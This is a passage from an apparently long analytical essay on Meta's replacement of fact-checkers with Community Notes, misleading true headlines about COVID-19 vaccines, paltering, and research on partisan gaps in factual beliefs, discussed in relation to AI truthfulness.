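### The fact-checkers' reply

Zuckerberg talked mostly about censorship. Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, replied that fact-checkers had never censored anything and that "Meta always held the cards". The International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025), signed by more than 100 fact-checking organisations, says that Meta's staff decided how to label and demote posts, and that Meta never acted on suggestions for less intrusive labels.

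Meta paid its partners, so the signatories had money at stake, but Meta's own documents support them. In November 2024 its rules on shared posts still said "we apply penalties". Soon after the announcement, Meta stopped demoting fact-checked posts for American users, before it had finished winding down the partnership. So it could have ended the penalties and kept the fact-checkers.

The reply does not answer the charge of bias, though. Fact-checkers knew that a "false" rating would greatly reduce a post's audience. If they had chosen or rated posts unfairly, one side would have received more of the penalties, no matter who designed them. But as the comparison of flagged posts showed, a higher count on one side can't show whether the fact-checkers were unfair.

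Meta had viewed the programme much more favourably in 2021, when it reported that 63% of surveyed users who had seen its warning screens thought it applied them fairly. That figure combines users of all parties, so it could hide a wide partisan gap, but it fits poorly with the claim that fact-checkers had destroyed more trust than they created. The timing also invites suspicion, because Trump, who had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg, was about to take office. Trump said "Probably, yeah" when a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats.

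### More notes, on different posts

Meta began testing notes in March 2025. About three weeks later it started showing them publicly and closed the American fact-checking programme. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a bridging rule like X's. Each note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, and users can now write notes on politicians' posts.

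In September 2025 Meta counted 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, about 6% of which it had published. A year later it counted more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The later total probably includes only published notes. If Meta had published only 6% of 50,000 notes, it would have published 3,000 in a year and a half, but Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 published notes from a single month in the autumn of 2026 for *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, an article for the news site Indicator. The number of published notes therefore seems to have risen from about 900 to more than 50,000 in a year, much faster than the two totals suggest.

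Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did with fact-checkers. But users choose different posts from the ones fact-checkers chose. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), Mantzarlis looked up the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

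Meta's new system seems to miss nearly everything AFP thought worth checking, though AFP's choices are not a complete list of the falsehoods that matter, and Meta points out that its system is newer than X's. About a quarter of the notes Mantzarlis collected before the 2026 midterm elections concerned American politics. Some debunked politicians' claims, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

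It is unclear whether the other 97% of AFP's posts lack notes because nobody proposed one or because the raters disagreed. X publishes its ratings, so outsiders could find out there. Meta publishes only a page with about 40 helpful notes from the previous day, although the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, says the company promised data "on par" with X's. Someone who suspected Meta of favouring one side under the old programme therefore cannot check whether it is doing so now.

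Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, makes a less convincing comparison between the 49.3 million pieces of content that Meta put fact-checking labels on in the European Union in 2025 and 50,000 American notes in a year and a half. The European figure counts every copy of a post that got a label, while the American one appears to count notes. Mündges also says that each copy of a post needs its own note, but Meta's current rules let one note spread to near-identical posts if contributors agree. Needing that agreement may still make notes spread more slowly than labels did.

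### The test in Latin America

On 9 September 2026 Meta began signing up contributors for a test of user notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. During the test, it will not show the notes to the public, and the fact-checkers will keep working. Once Meta is confident that notes work well, it plans to publish them and move away from fact-checking. Mündges complains that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

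In 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board what it should consider when deciding whether to leave any country out of its expansion of Community Notes, and admitted that it had "limited data" from the United States. In its March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board said notes could improve debate if they were numerous, fast and hard to manipulate. It also warned that they could cause harm under repressive governments, in some elections and during conflicts.

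When the Latin American test began, the Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta "not to consider community notes a direct replacement for factchecking" and asked it to release US results before expanding. Meta had told the Board that the two programmes serve different purposes. The Board argues that, if so, the success of community notes is no reason to end fact-checking.

### Whether people trust users more than experts

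Meta simultaneously replaced expert fact-checkers with users, replaced warning labels with short explanations, and removed the penalty for flagged posts. If distrust of the experts was the main problem, replacing them should have helped even without the other two changes.

Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs tested this in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*. They showed 1,810 Americans, balanced by party, 18 misleading posts and 18 that were not misleading. One group saw no fact-checks. For the others, each misleading post carried either a flag with no explanation, from expert or community fact-checkers, or a real note from X that explained the problem. Participants rated how misleading each post was and how much they trusted the fact-checks.

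People trusted the community flag 1.3 points less than the expert flag on a 100-point scale. They trusted the note 4.8 points more than the expert flag. The table shows the effects by party.

| Effect in points out of 100 | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust gained by replacing an expert flag with a note** | | |
| Post favours neither side | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Post favours the other side | 4.0 | 4.5 |
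| Post favours the participant's own side | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| **Increase in how misleading people rated misleading posts** | | |
| Expert flag | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Community flag | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Note | 8.1 | 11.0 |

Trump supporters responded equally to both flags, so naming ordinary users as the judges did not make a flag more persuasive to the group Meta was supposedly losing. The explanation in the notes raised trust on both sides, but more among Biden supporters, so it did not close the gap between them. Notes had the least effect on Trump supporters when the misleading post suited their politics.

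No group saw an explanation written by experts, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted one just as much. A flag with no explanation is also a poor stand-in for Meta's old labels, which linked to the fact-checker's article. The experiment didn't test penalties either, and some conservatives may prefer Meta's new system, regardless of who does the judging, because it no longer hides their posts.

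### How often notes cite fact-checkers

Later research examines how people respond to notes that rely on professional fact-checks. In *Community Notes*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) collected 671,358 notes that X users had written in 79 languages between September 2024 and June 2025. They searched the notes for links to 185 fact-checkers in the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies organisations that meet its standards of fairness and transparency.

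Only 3.2% of the notes had such a link, but those notes did better. Raters found 12.7% of them helpful, compared with 8.1% of the rest, and judged 1.2% not helpful, compared with 3.8%. The advantage varied a lot by language:

| Language | Notes citing a fact-checker | Of those, rated helpful | All notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 3.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
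| Portuguese | 3.4% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| Japanese | 1.7% | 25.2% | 11.6% |
| Turkish | 2.1% | 26.0% | 16.5% |
| Italian | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.0% |

Raters may not have favored these notes because they linked to fact-checks, since fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong. But if people on one side had rejected fact-checkers' work on sight, the notes should have done poorly under a bridging rule, which requires agreement among raters who usually disagree, and in most of the larger languages they didn't.

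Fact-checkers often argue that user notes depend on them. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations, quotes the Oversight Board's finding that fact-checkers are among the sources that notes cite most. But only about 5% of the notes that X published cited a certified fact-checker, based on figures in Stewart and colleagues, and another study they describe puts the share at 7% for published English notes. Most notes would therefore still have their sources if every fact-checker closed. Fact-checkers can still be among the most cited sources because the other links are spread over a great many websites.

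Counting links probably understates how much notes depend on fact-checkers, however, because someone who learns from a fact-check that a photograph is old may link to the original photograph instead. Small languages are also more exposed to the loss of a fact-checker. Twenty-four languages have only one certified organisation that writes mainly in them. Among notes in Norwegian, one of these languages, 6.7% cited a fact-checker, and three-quarters of those linked to the Norwegian one.

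Meta's decision could shrink this supply of evidence. Only 26.7% of the network's certified organisations received no money from Meta, and in a survey about the end of the partnership, 8% said they might have to close. The users who take over from fact-checkers would then have fewer fact-checking articles to draw on.

### Contested authority and shared evidence

A conservative who thinks PolitiFact has no right to label posts can still approve a note that links to a PolitiFact article. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's American data, notes that cited fact-checks did especially well when right-leaning people had written them. Someone who approves such a note accepts that the evidence is useful in this case, but can still object to PolitiFact's choice of claims or to letting its verdict reduce a post's reach.

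So people can disagree about who has the authority to judge while relying on much of the same evidence. This supports the argument that AI truthfulness can rest on agreed facts, but it applies only to notes that pass, and raters may approve a note without opening its link.

People who rely on the same evidence can also repeat the same errors. If users had written notes about Li-Meng Yan's claim in September 2020, many would probably have cited PolitiFact's verdict that the genome ruled out engineering. Raters from both parties might have approved those notes, but their agreement would have added little support for the verdict, because they would all have relied on the same article.

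An AI developer who replaces expert labellers with a politically balanced crowd could have the same problem. If the crowd looks up its answers in the experts' articles, the new labels will mostly repeat the old ones, including the mistakes. The developer would need to record which sources the labellers used and count ten labels based on one article as roughly one piece of evidence.

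## True but misleading claims: vaccine stories on Facebook

Fact-checkers and user notes mostly deal with false statements, but people can also form false beliefs from true ones. In early 2021, as Americans began getting vaccinated against COVID-19, fact-checkers flagged false stories about the vaccines on Facebook, but far more people saw accurate news stories that made the vaccines sound dangerous. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effects of both in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, May 2024).

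### Persuasion multiplied by exposure

The three researchers reasoned that a story changes behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it, so they estimated its persuasiveness and its reach and multiplied the two.

To measure persuasion, researchers ran randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some false and some from mainstream newspapers, and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. False claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points, according to *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it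 suggested that the vaccine damages people's health, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

Allen, Watts and Rand then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook between January and March 2021. They knew from Facebook data how many users had seen each link.

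| | Flagged by fact-checkers | Vaccine-sceptical but not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions, averaged over all US users | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

Dividing 2.28 by 0.05 gives about 46, the figure most news reports quoted. For flagged stories, a fall of 0.05 percentage points across Facebook's 233 million American users is about 117,000 people, or 1.3 for every 100 views. This is close to the 1.5 points found in the experiments.

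The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by the news that health officials were investigating why. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but many people probably didn't read that far. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts, in which people had shared 75% of news links without opening them.

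### What the 46-fold figure compares

The figure compares flagged stories with unflagged ones, so it only roughly compares false stories with true ones. Websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, while flagged stories received only 0.3%. Some of the unflagged stories on those sites were probably false, but nobody had checked them.

Fact-checking may also have helped keep views of the flagged stories low, because Facebook showed posts rated false to fewer people. The comparison doesn't measure how much harm those stories would have done if nobody had flagged them, so it is a poor argument for abandoning fact-checks.

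The size of the effect is also uncertain. Survey participants read the headlines they are shown, but Facebook users may scroll past them, and someone who has already seen four alarming stories may not be much affected by a fifth. Some people who intend to get vaccinated also never do. A fall of 2.28 percentage points in vaccination intentions across 233 million users is about 5.3 million people, but the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without these stories, so they apparently assumed that many of those who lost the intention would not have been vaccinated anyway. Allen called the 3 million figure a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

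The direction of the result seems much more certain than its size. The doctor story had so many views that it would have had as much total effect as all the flagged stories combined, even if each view had only a sixth of the effect of a view of a flagged story.

But a story can make people less willing to get vaccinated without giving them a false belief. A reader might learn of a vaccine's real side effect, understand how rare it is, and still decide against the vaccine. Allen, Watts and Rand measured persuasion, but to call a story misleading we also need to know what its readers came to believe.

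### How a true sentence misleads

The doctor headline suggests a cause by putting two events next to each other, and it leaves out the base rate, which is how often people die in any two-week period. Suppose 10 million people get vaccinated, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year. Even if the vaccine is harmless, about 380 of them (10,000,000 × 0.001 × 14/365) will die within two weeks of getting it, and a newspaper could run a true story about each death.

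Another true headline, from *The Washington Post* in 2022, announced that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID-19 deaths. This can happen even when a vaccine works well, simply because most people have had it. If 80% of a population is vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 70%, the vaccinated share of deaths is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) = 55%

The newspaper changed the headline three days later.

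People also draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention. If someone asks who came to the party and you answer "Amy and Bonnie", they will assume that nobody else came, although your answer would still be true if ten others had. Linguists call this inference a quantity implicature. A headline in *The Hill* reported a health expert saying that vaccinated people were spreading the delta variant. The headline didn't mention unvaccinated people, so a reader could easily think that the vaccinated were the main spreaders. The article said only that vaccinated people might still be able to catch and transmit the virus.

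Sometimes including a single number would keep a true story from misleading readers. Allen told Penn Engineering that the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Trump. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### Two true statements about wages

The choice of a starting year can mislead in the same way. These are invented figures for average hourly pay in one country, adjusted for inflation:

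| Year | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $24.00 |
| 2020 | $26.00 |
| 2022 | $23.50 |
| 2024 | $25.00 |

In 2024 a minister says, "Real wages have risen 6% since 2022." The opposition replies, "Real wages have fallen 4% since 2020." Both claims are true. The minister's supporters conclude that workers are doing well, and the opposition's supporters that they are getting poorer. Measured from 2018, real wages have risen 4%.

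The choice of starting year depends partly on facts, not just politics. Suppose a lockdown in 2020 put many low-paid people out of work. Average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise, because those people would no longer be counted. That would make 2020 a bad starting year for measuring how a typical worker's pay has changed, whichever party benefits. 2022 would also be a bad starting year if pay was unusually low then. A fair summary might be that pay has partly recovered from its low in 2022 and is slightly higher than in 2018.

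*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes a real case in which Biden's White House posted that 750,000 manufacturing jobs had been created under his leadership. Users added a Community Note saying this was true compared with 2021, but the gain since 2020 was about 150,000. The note passed the bridging rule, so people with opposing politics can sometimes agree on which comparison a post should have included.

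### Deceiving people with the truth

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) studies paltering, which is deliberately misleading others with true statements. Someone who palters creates a mistaken belief, whereas someone who lies by omission keeps quiet and lets one stand. The paper's opening example is Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made this true, because the relationship had ended months earlier.

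In a survey of 65 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, about two-thirds said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 80% thought of it as honest. In a later experiment, people deceived this way judged paltering to be as unethical as an outright lie, although outside observers were more lenient. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that people who discovered either kind of deception were reluctant to do business with the deceiver again.

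These were negotiations over money, and politics may work differently. But if partisans judge the same way, they will see their own side's selective facts as honest and the other side's as lies, and each side will think the fact-checker is treating it unfairly.

Paltering also shows that truthfulness and honesty are different standards for AI, because a system that palters can be truthful but not honest. An honest system can still mislead people by accident, as the *Tribune*'s headline writer may have done.

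### Accurate stories that support false ones

People can use an accurate story in misleading ways, whatever its author intended. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, examined links that a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. They looked for mainstream articles that were especially popular with people who also shared articles from sites known for publishing falsehoods, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets.

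Software reduced each text to statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". Goel and colleagues called such a statement a potentially misleading narrative if it recurred in articles from the unreliable sites or appeared in a claim that fact-checkers had rated false. The mainstream articles popular with sharers of fake news contained 0.94 of these narratives on average, and the comparison articles contained 0.58. After the researchers adjusted for the politics of each article's audience, an article in the first group still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing one.

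That difference is modest, and the comparison articles' 0.58 shows how often ordinary reporting matches such a narrative by chance. A match also doesn't show that an article misled anyone, since a reporter may mention a false claim to refute it. The researchers read nine matched vaccine articles from liberal outlets. Three had misleading or oversimplified headlines, two were old stories that people had revived in a new context, and four had no obvious misleading use.

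In 2020, people who had shared false stories about voter fraud also shared a 2012 *New York Times* article about faulty postal ballots, and some said that even the *Times* agreed with them. *Behind the Paper* reports that the potential audience for the mainstream articles was more than twice that of the fake news. So people who want to spread a false story have good reason to use a reputable newspaper, and a fact-checker who looks only for false statements will find nothing wrong with the article.

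### Why "missing context" looks biased

Facebook had a "missing context" rating for such posts. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024) defines the term as content that implies a false claim without directly stating it, for example by using selected data from a study to suggest a conclusion the study didn't reach. Fact-checkers had asked for something like this. In *Facebook's content verification efforts still insufficient to fight false news*, Phillips of the British organisation Full Fact described viral posts that listed real side effects of vaccines without saying how likely they were, so neither "true" nor "false" described the posts well.

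Someone who objects to a "false" rating can try to prove that the claim is true. That doesn't work against a "missing context" rating, because the fact-checker may already agree that the claim is true. Every true statement leaves something out, so a fact-checker could apply the rating to almost anything and has to decide which omissions matter. The same kind of judgement made fact-checkers disagree most in the middle of the verdict scale. A "missing context" rating is much harder to defend against accusations of bias than a "false" rating, though nobody seems to have counted whether it attracts more of them.

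One such dispute began in November 2021, when the medical journal *The BMJ* reported poor research practices at Ventavia, a company that helped run the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Lead Stories, one of Facebook's fact-checkers, rated the article "missing context". In *Facebook versus the BMJ*, also published in the journal, Coombes and Davies (2022) complained that Lead Stories hadn't identified any errors. Its managing editor had told them that Lead Stories was questioning only the article's "comprehensiveness".

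Miller (2021) explained in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter* what the fact-checker thought was missing. The headline didn't mention that the allegations concerned 3 of the trial's 153 sites. Miller also thought readers should know that the whistleblower, Brook Jackson, had agreed on Twitter with a prominent opponent of vaccines and welcomed a court ruling against a vaccine mandate.

The number of sites is useful context, because a reader who saw only the headline might think the whole trial was in doubt. Jackson's opinions are much less relevant, since they don't change what happened at Ventavia. They might have mattered if the story had rested on Jackson's word alone, but *The BMJ* had dozens of internal documents. Lead Stories' decision to include Jackson's opinions made it easy for critics to say it was defending vaccines rather than checking facts.

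Conservatives have made similar complaints. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, objected when Facebook attached a Lead Stories fact-check to an article in *The Federalist* about British vaccine data. The fact-check made the same base-rate point, explaining how vaccinated people could make up four in five COVID-19 deaths even if the vaccine worked. But the group said that Lead Stories had written it about a different article and that *The Federalist* had never used that statistic. If so, Facebook attached a correct explanation to the wrong article.

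Others thought the rating was too mild. The Markup's *Trump's False Posts Were Treated with Kid Gloves by Facebook* (2021) found that rating about 38 times in a sample of posts, including on some that endorsed a conspiracy theory.

### Whether a court can call it opinion

The journalist John Stossel sued Meta and the fact-checker Science Feedback over this kind of judgement. In a 2020 video about California's forest fires, he said climate change had made things worse but bad policies were the biggest cause. Facebook labelled the video "missing context" and linked to an article about the claim "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change." Stossel replied that he had never claimed this in the video.

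A federal judge in the Northern District of California dismissed *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022), holding that the label reflected a "subjective judgment" and that the fact-checker's interpretation of the video could not be proved true or false. The judge was deciding whether the statements could count as defamation, though critics of fact-checking could quote the ruling as an admission that the ratings are only opinions. The judge took the same view of a "partly false" label on another of Stossel's videos, so the ruling doesn't show that "missing context" is any more subjective than other ratings.

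How viewers understood the video is also a factual question. Someone could show it to a few hundred people and ask whether, according to the video, climate change had contributed to the fires. If most said no, the fact-checker would have described the video's message fairly, even though Stossel's words were more careful.

### Asking readers what they believe

Meta's definition makes such a test possible, because it requires the post to imply a false claim. A fact-checker can write that claim down, show the post to randomly chosen readers, and find out whether more of them believe the claim afterwards. The same experiment can show which context helps. These are invented results for the headline about vaccinated people making up most deaths:

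| What people saw | Share who think vaccination doesn't reduce the risk of death |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The headline | 45% |
| The headline and the share of the population that is vaccinated | 23% |
| The headline and the newspaper's past editorials on lockdowns | 44% |

Here the headline misleads a quarter of readers. Adding the vaccination rate corrects nearly all of that, while mentioning the editorials makes almost no difference. An editor who insisted on mentioning the editorials would have been wrong about which context mattered, and readers of any party could check the result. In the Ventavia case, Lead Stories could have asked people how many trial sites the allegations concerned. Miller instead pointed to anti-vaccine activists who cited the article as proof that the entire trial was fraudulent. That is weak evidence that the article misled them, because they may have believed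 this already.

Fact-checkers rarely have time to run an experiment on every post, but they could test a sample to learn which omissions usually mislead people. They now tend to guess, as do AI systems that do similar work. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) instructs a language model to attach a note, even to a true post, if it would keep a "reasonable reader" from being misled, so the model has to guess how that reader would interpret the post. Experiments could also provide the estimates of how listeners interpret ambiguous statements that Evans and colleagues need to score them.

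The test works only where somebody knows the right answer. It can show whether viewers of Stossel's video think climate change played no part in the fires, but not whether bad policy was the "biggest" cause, because that depends on how one divides the blame.

Some value judgements also remain when the answer is known. Somebody has to choose which false beliefs to test for, and an editor who tested only Republicans' accurate posts would be biased even if the experiments were run well. Somebody also has to decide how many misled readers justify a label. Even a small percentage can be many people, since 2% of the doctor story's 54.9 million views is more than a million. Allen, Watts and Rand describe the trade-off between preventing such harm and protecting free expression as a normative question without a straightforward solution.

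So the choice of context is partly a value judgement, but much of it can be tested with evidence. An AI developer can use the same method on a chatbot, which has to choose a starting year whenever someone asks whether wages have gone up. An answer that mentioned only the 6% rise since 2022 would pass a check of each sentence against the statistics. The developer could find out whether it had misled readers by asking them afterwards whether pay was higher or lower than in 2020, and might catch a problem that a test for political slant would miss.

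## How much of what people ask about is politically disputed

Fact-checkers and Community Notes raters mostly deal with disputed claims. If such claims are only a small share of what people ask an AI system, a developer could train it mainly on undisputed facts and treat the disputed claims as a special case.

Polls suggest a large share of what people ask about is politically disputed. By 1988, unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% during Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a survey from that year, cited in *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015), more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

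### Paying people for correct answers

Prior and colleagues suspected that some people answer such questions out of loyalty to their party. They tested this in national surveys of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, both while George W. Bush was president. Each survey had five factual questions, on topics such as the unemployment rate and the share of people without health insurance. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004, or $2 in 2008. Another group in 2008 got no money but read a request to answer as accurately as possible. All respondents had a time limit, which made it hard to look up the answers.

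The researchers called an error congenial if it made the person's own party look better, as when a Republican underestimated unemployment under Bush. They measured bias as the share of congenial errors minus the share of uncongenial ones.

| Answers in both surveys | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial errors | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Uncongenial errors | 28.1% | 28.7% |
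| Bias | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

Payment removed nearly half the bias. In 2008 the request without payment worked about as well, reducing bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, while payment reduced it to 3.8. These estimates are rough, though, and the 5.4-point reduction in the table has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be anything from almost zero to about 10 points.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments with different questions and samples. Paying people for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by slightly more than half. When they also paid people for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank further. So some people who give partisan answers know they are guessing.

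Republicans who think the government's unemployment figures are rigged might still give the official figure if researchers count it as correct and pay $2 for it. The unpaid request has the same problem, because in it the researchers said that the government gathers economic statistics and that they wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. So the experiments show that many people can report an unwelcome official figure, but not that they all believe it. This finding is still useful to an AI developer, because a chatbot can say what the official figure is and who published it.

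### Smaller effects in later studies

Later research suggests that the typical effect is smaller. Matthew Graham's 2026 reanalysis of 44 studies, summarised in PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, found that payments and similar techniques reduced partisan differences across 242 questions by about 25% on average. They also raised the correlation between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers from 0.81 to 0.86. So even without these techniques, the parties' answers tend to rise and fall together from one question to the next, though a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant gap between them.

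The effect seems to depend heavily on the subject. *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026), a preliminary paper, reports that payments reduced the partisan gap in inflation expectations by about 70% around the 2024 election. But *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which partisan differences over the state of the economy after the same election seemed mostly sincere. Perhaps people are less sure of their forecasts than of their views of the present.

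Beliefs about election fraud seem to be sincere too. Graham and Yair (2023) found little evidence that people were only pretending to believe that fraud decided the 2020 election. About half of those who endorsed the claim were confident of it, and the rest thought it was probably true.

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let people search for information before answering. Payments reduced the partisan gap only modestly. People chose news with the same slant as their usual news, according to PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*. People who try hard to answer correctly can therefore still rely on sources that mislead them. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, reviewed the evidence for insincere answers and judged it limited and ambiguous.

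So insincere answers probably explain part of the partisan gap in most polls, but less than the two 2015 papers suggested. A good deal of the rest comes from respondents guessing.

### Survey wording and guesses

The way pollsters write questions can also inflate the partisan gap. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap*, gave people nine questions on subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. One version copied common features of commercial polls, such as leaving out a "don't know" option and mentioning that some people believe the false answer. In that version, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. When the researchers removed those features and discouraged guessing, the gap fell to about 22 points.

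Counting only answers that people were completely sure of reduced the gap between the parties to about 10 points. But part of that drop is arithmetic. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of the other answer correctly, and half of the correct answers on each side are confident. Counting only confident answers gives 30% and 20%, so the gap halves from 20 points to 10, even though the first party is still 1.5 times as likely to be right. The method also treats someone who is confidently wrong the same as someone who doesn't know.

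*A Gap in Our Understanding* (Roush and Sood, 2022) covers 187 questions from 47 American surveys between 1986 and 2016. On average, supporters of the party that a fact favoured were 6.5 points more likely to know it than supporters of the other party. Fewer than a third of the gaps were above 10 points, and in 28% of cases supporters of the favoured party were less likely to know the fact.

Vague answer options added about 6.5 points to the gap. Suppose unemployment rises from 4.0% to 4.2% under a Republican president, and a Democrat and a Republican both know the exact figures. The Democrat may say that unemployment "got worse" and the Republican that it "stayed about the same". A pollster would record this as a disagreement about the facts, although the two disagree only about whether 0.2 points matters.

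Roush and Sood compare their result with two Pew polls, in which the parties differed by an average of 19 points on the country's top priorities and 36 points on political values. This fairly directly supports the idea that people disagree less about facts than about values. The 6.5-point average for facts somewhat understates the disagreement, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. The average gap regardless of direction is 9.2 points, which is still far below 36.

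The parties can also disagree widely when the gap in correct answers is small. On average, only about 42% of each party answered correctly. Suppose 40% of each party knows the size of the federal debt, the remaining Democrats guess too low and the remaining Republicans guess too high. The gap in correct answers is zero, although most Democrats disagree with most Republicans. Prior and colleagues' measure would detect this disagreement because it tracks the direction of errors.

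### True and fake news

In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) tested how well Americans recognise recent political news. Each month, a panel of mainstream journalists picked the three most important Reuters stories about the federal government. The researchers mixed these with three fake stories, either taken from Snopes or invented by the journalists. About 15,000 people took part over 11 monthly surveys and could earn money by picking out the true stories.

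Given one typical true story and one typical fake, 82% of people would choose the true one. An estimated 47% would be confident in the true story, giving it odds of at least nine to one, and 3% would be equally confident in the fake. The remaining half would be unsure.

| Comparison | Increase in the chance of choosing the true story | Increase in the chance of giving it at least three-to-one odds |
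|---|---|---|
| True story favours one's own party, not the other | 2 points | 4 points |
| Aged over 52, not under | 6 points | 9 points |
| Older, college-educated, male, white and on a higher income, compared with the opposite on all five | 18 points | – |

Of the five traits, age had the largest effect on whether people recognised a true story, followed by education, and each trait mattered more than party loyalty.

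The party effect might have been larger without payment. The quiz also tested only whether people knew that something had happened, and two people who know that Congress passed a bill can still disagree about what it will do. Still, half were unsure and only 3% were confidently wrong, so people who ask a chatbot about the news probably lack an answer more often than they hold a rival one.

### The denominator problem

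Angelucci and Prat point out that the results of such quizzes depend on which stories the researchers choose. In an earlier study, 65% of people remembered that President Bush had travelled to Europe, but only 14% remembered a debate in Congress about health insurance. Researchers cannot draw a fair sample of stories because nobody can list all the news stories of a month.

The same problem affects any claim that only a small share of facts is disputed, because there is no natural list of facts to count. Someone could add the heights of buildings and the boiling points of chemicals to a list until the disputed share was practically zero, but a developer would learn nothing from that about what users ask.

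Suppose a country has 1,000 facts that anyone cares about, and 20 of them are politically disputed. These invented figures show how much the disputed share depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Disputed | Undisputed | Disputed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Questions to a chatbot, if people ask about each disputed fact five times as often | 100 | 980 | 9% |
| News stories, if every disputed fact gets a story but only a tenth of the others do | 20 | 98 | 17% |
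| Flagged posts, if each disputed fact gets ten posts and users flag half of them, while each other fact gets one post and users flag 1% | 100 | 9.8 | 91% |

All four rows describe the same country. Flagged posts tend to concern subjects people already argue about, so someone who studies them could easily overestimate how much people disagree, while someone who studies encyclopedias could underestimate it.

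Most of Roush and Sood's questions came from researchers who were looking for facts that would divide the parties, so large partisan gaps are probably rarer among factual questions in general. But neither set of questions matches what people ask a chatbot.

### Political questions to chatbots

*Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports on a national survey of 2,954 Americans in October 2025. About 20% had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, with almost no difference between the parties. When asked what they had used chatbots for, only 33% of this group chose "finding information about politics", which is about 7% of all adults. The others had apparently come across political information while doing something else. Of the whole group, 44% had used a chatbot to check current events.

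These are shares of people, and the share of questions could be much lower. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 adults each ask a chatbot 30 questions a week, or 15,000 in total. If the 7% of adults who look for political information (70 people) each ask three political questions a week, that is 210 questions, or 1.4% of the total. If they each ask ten, it is 4.7%.

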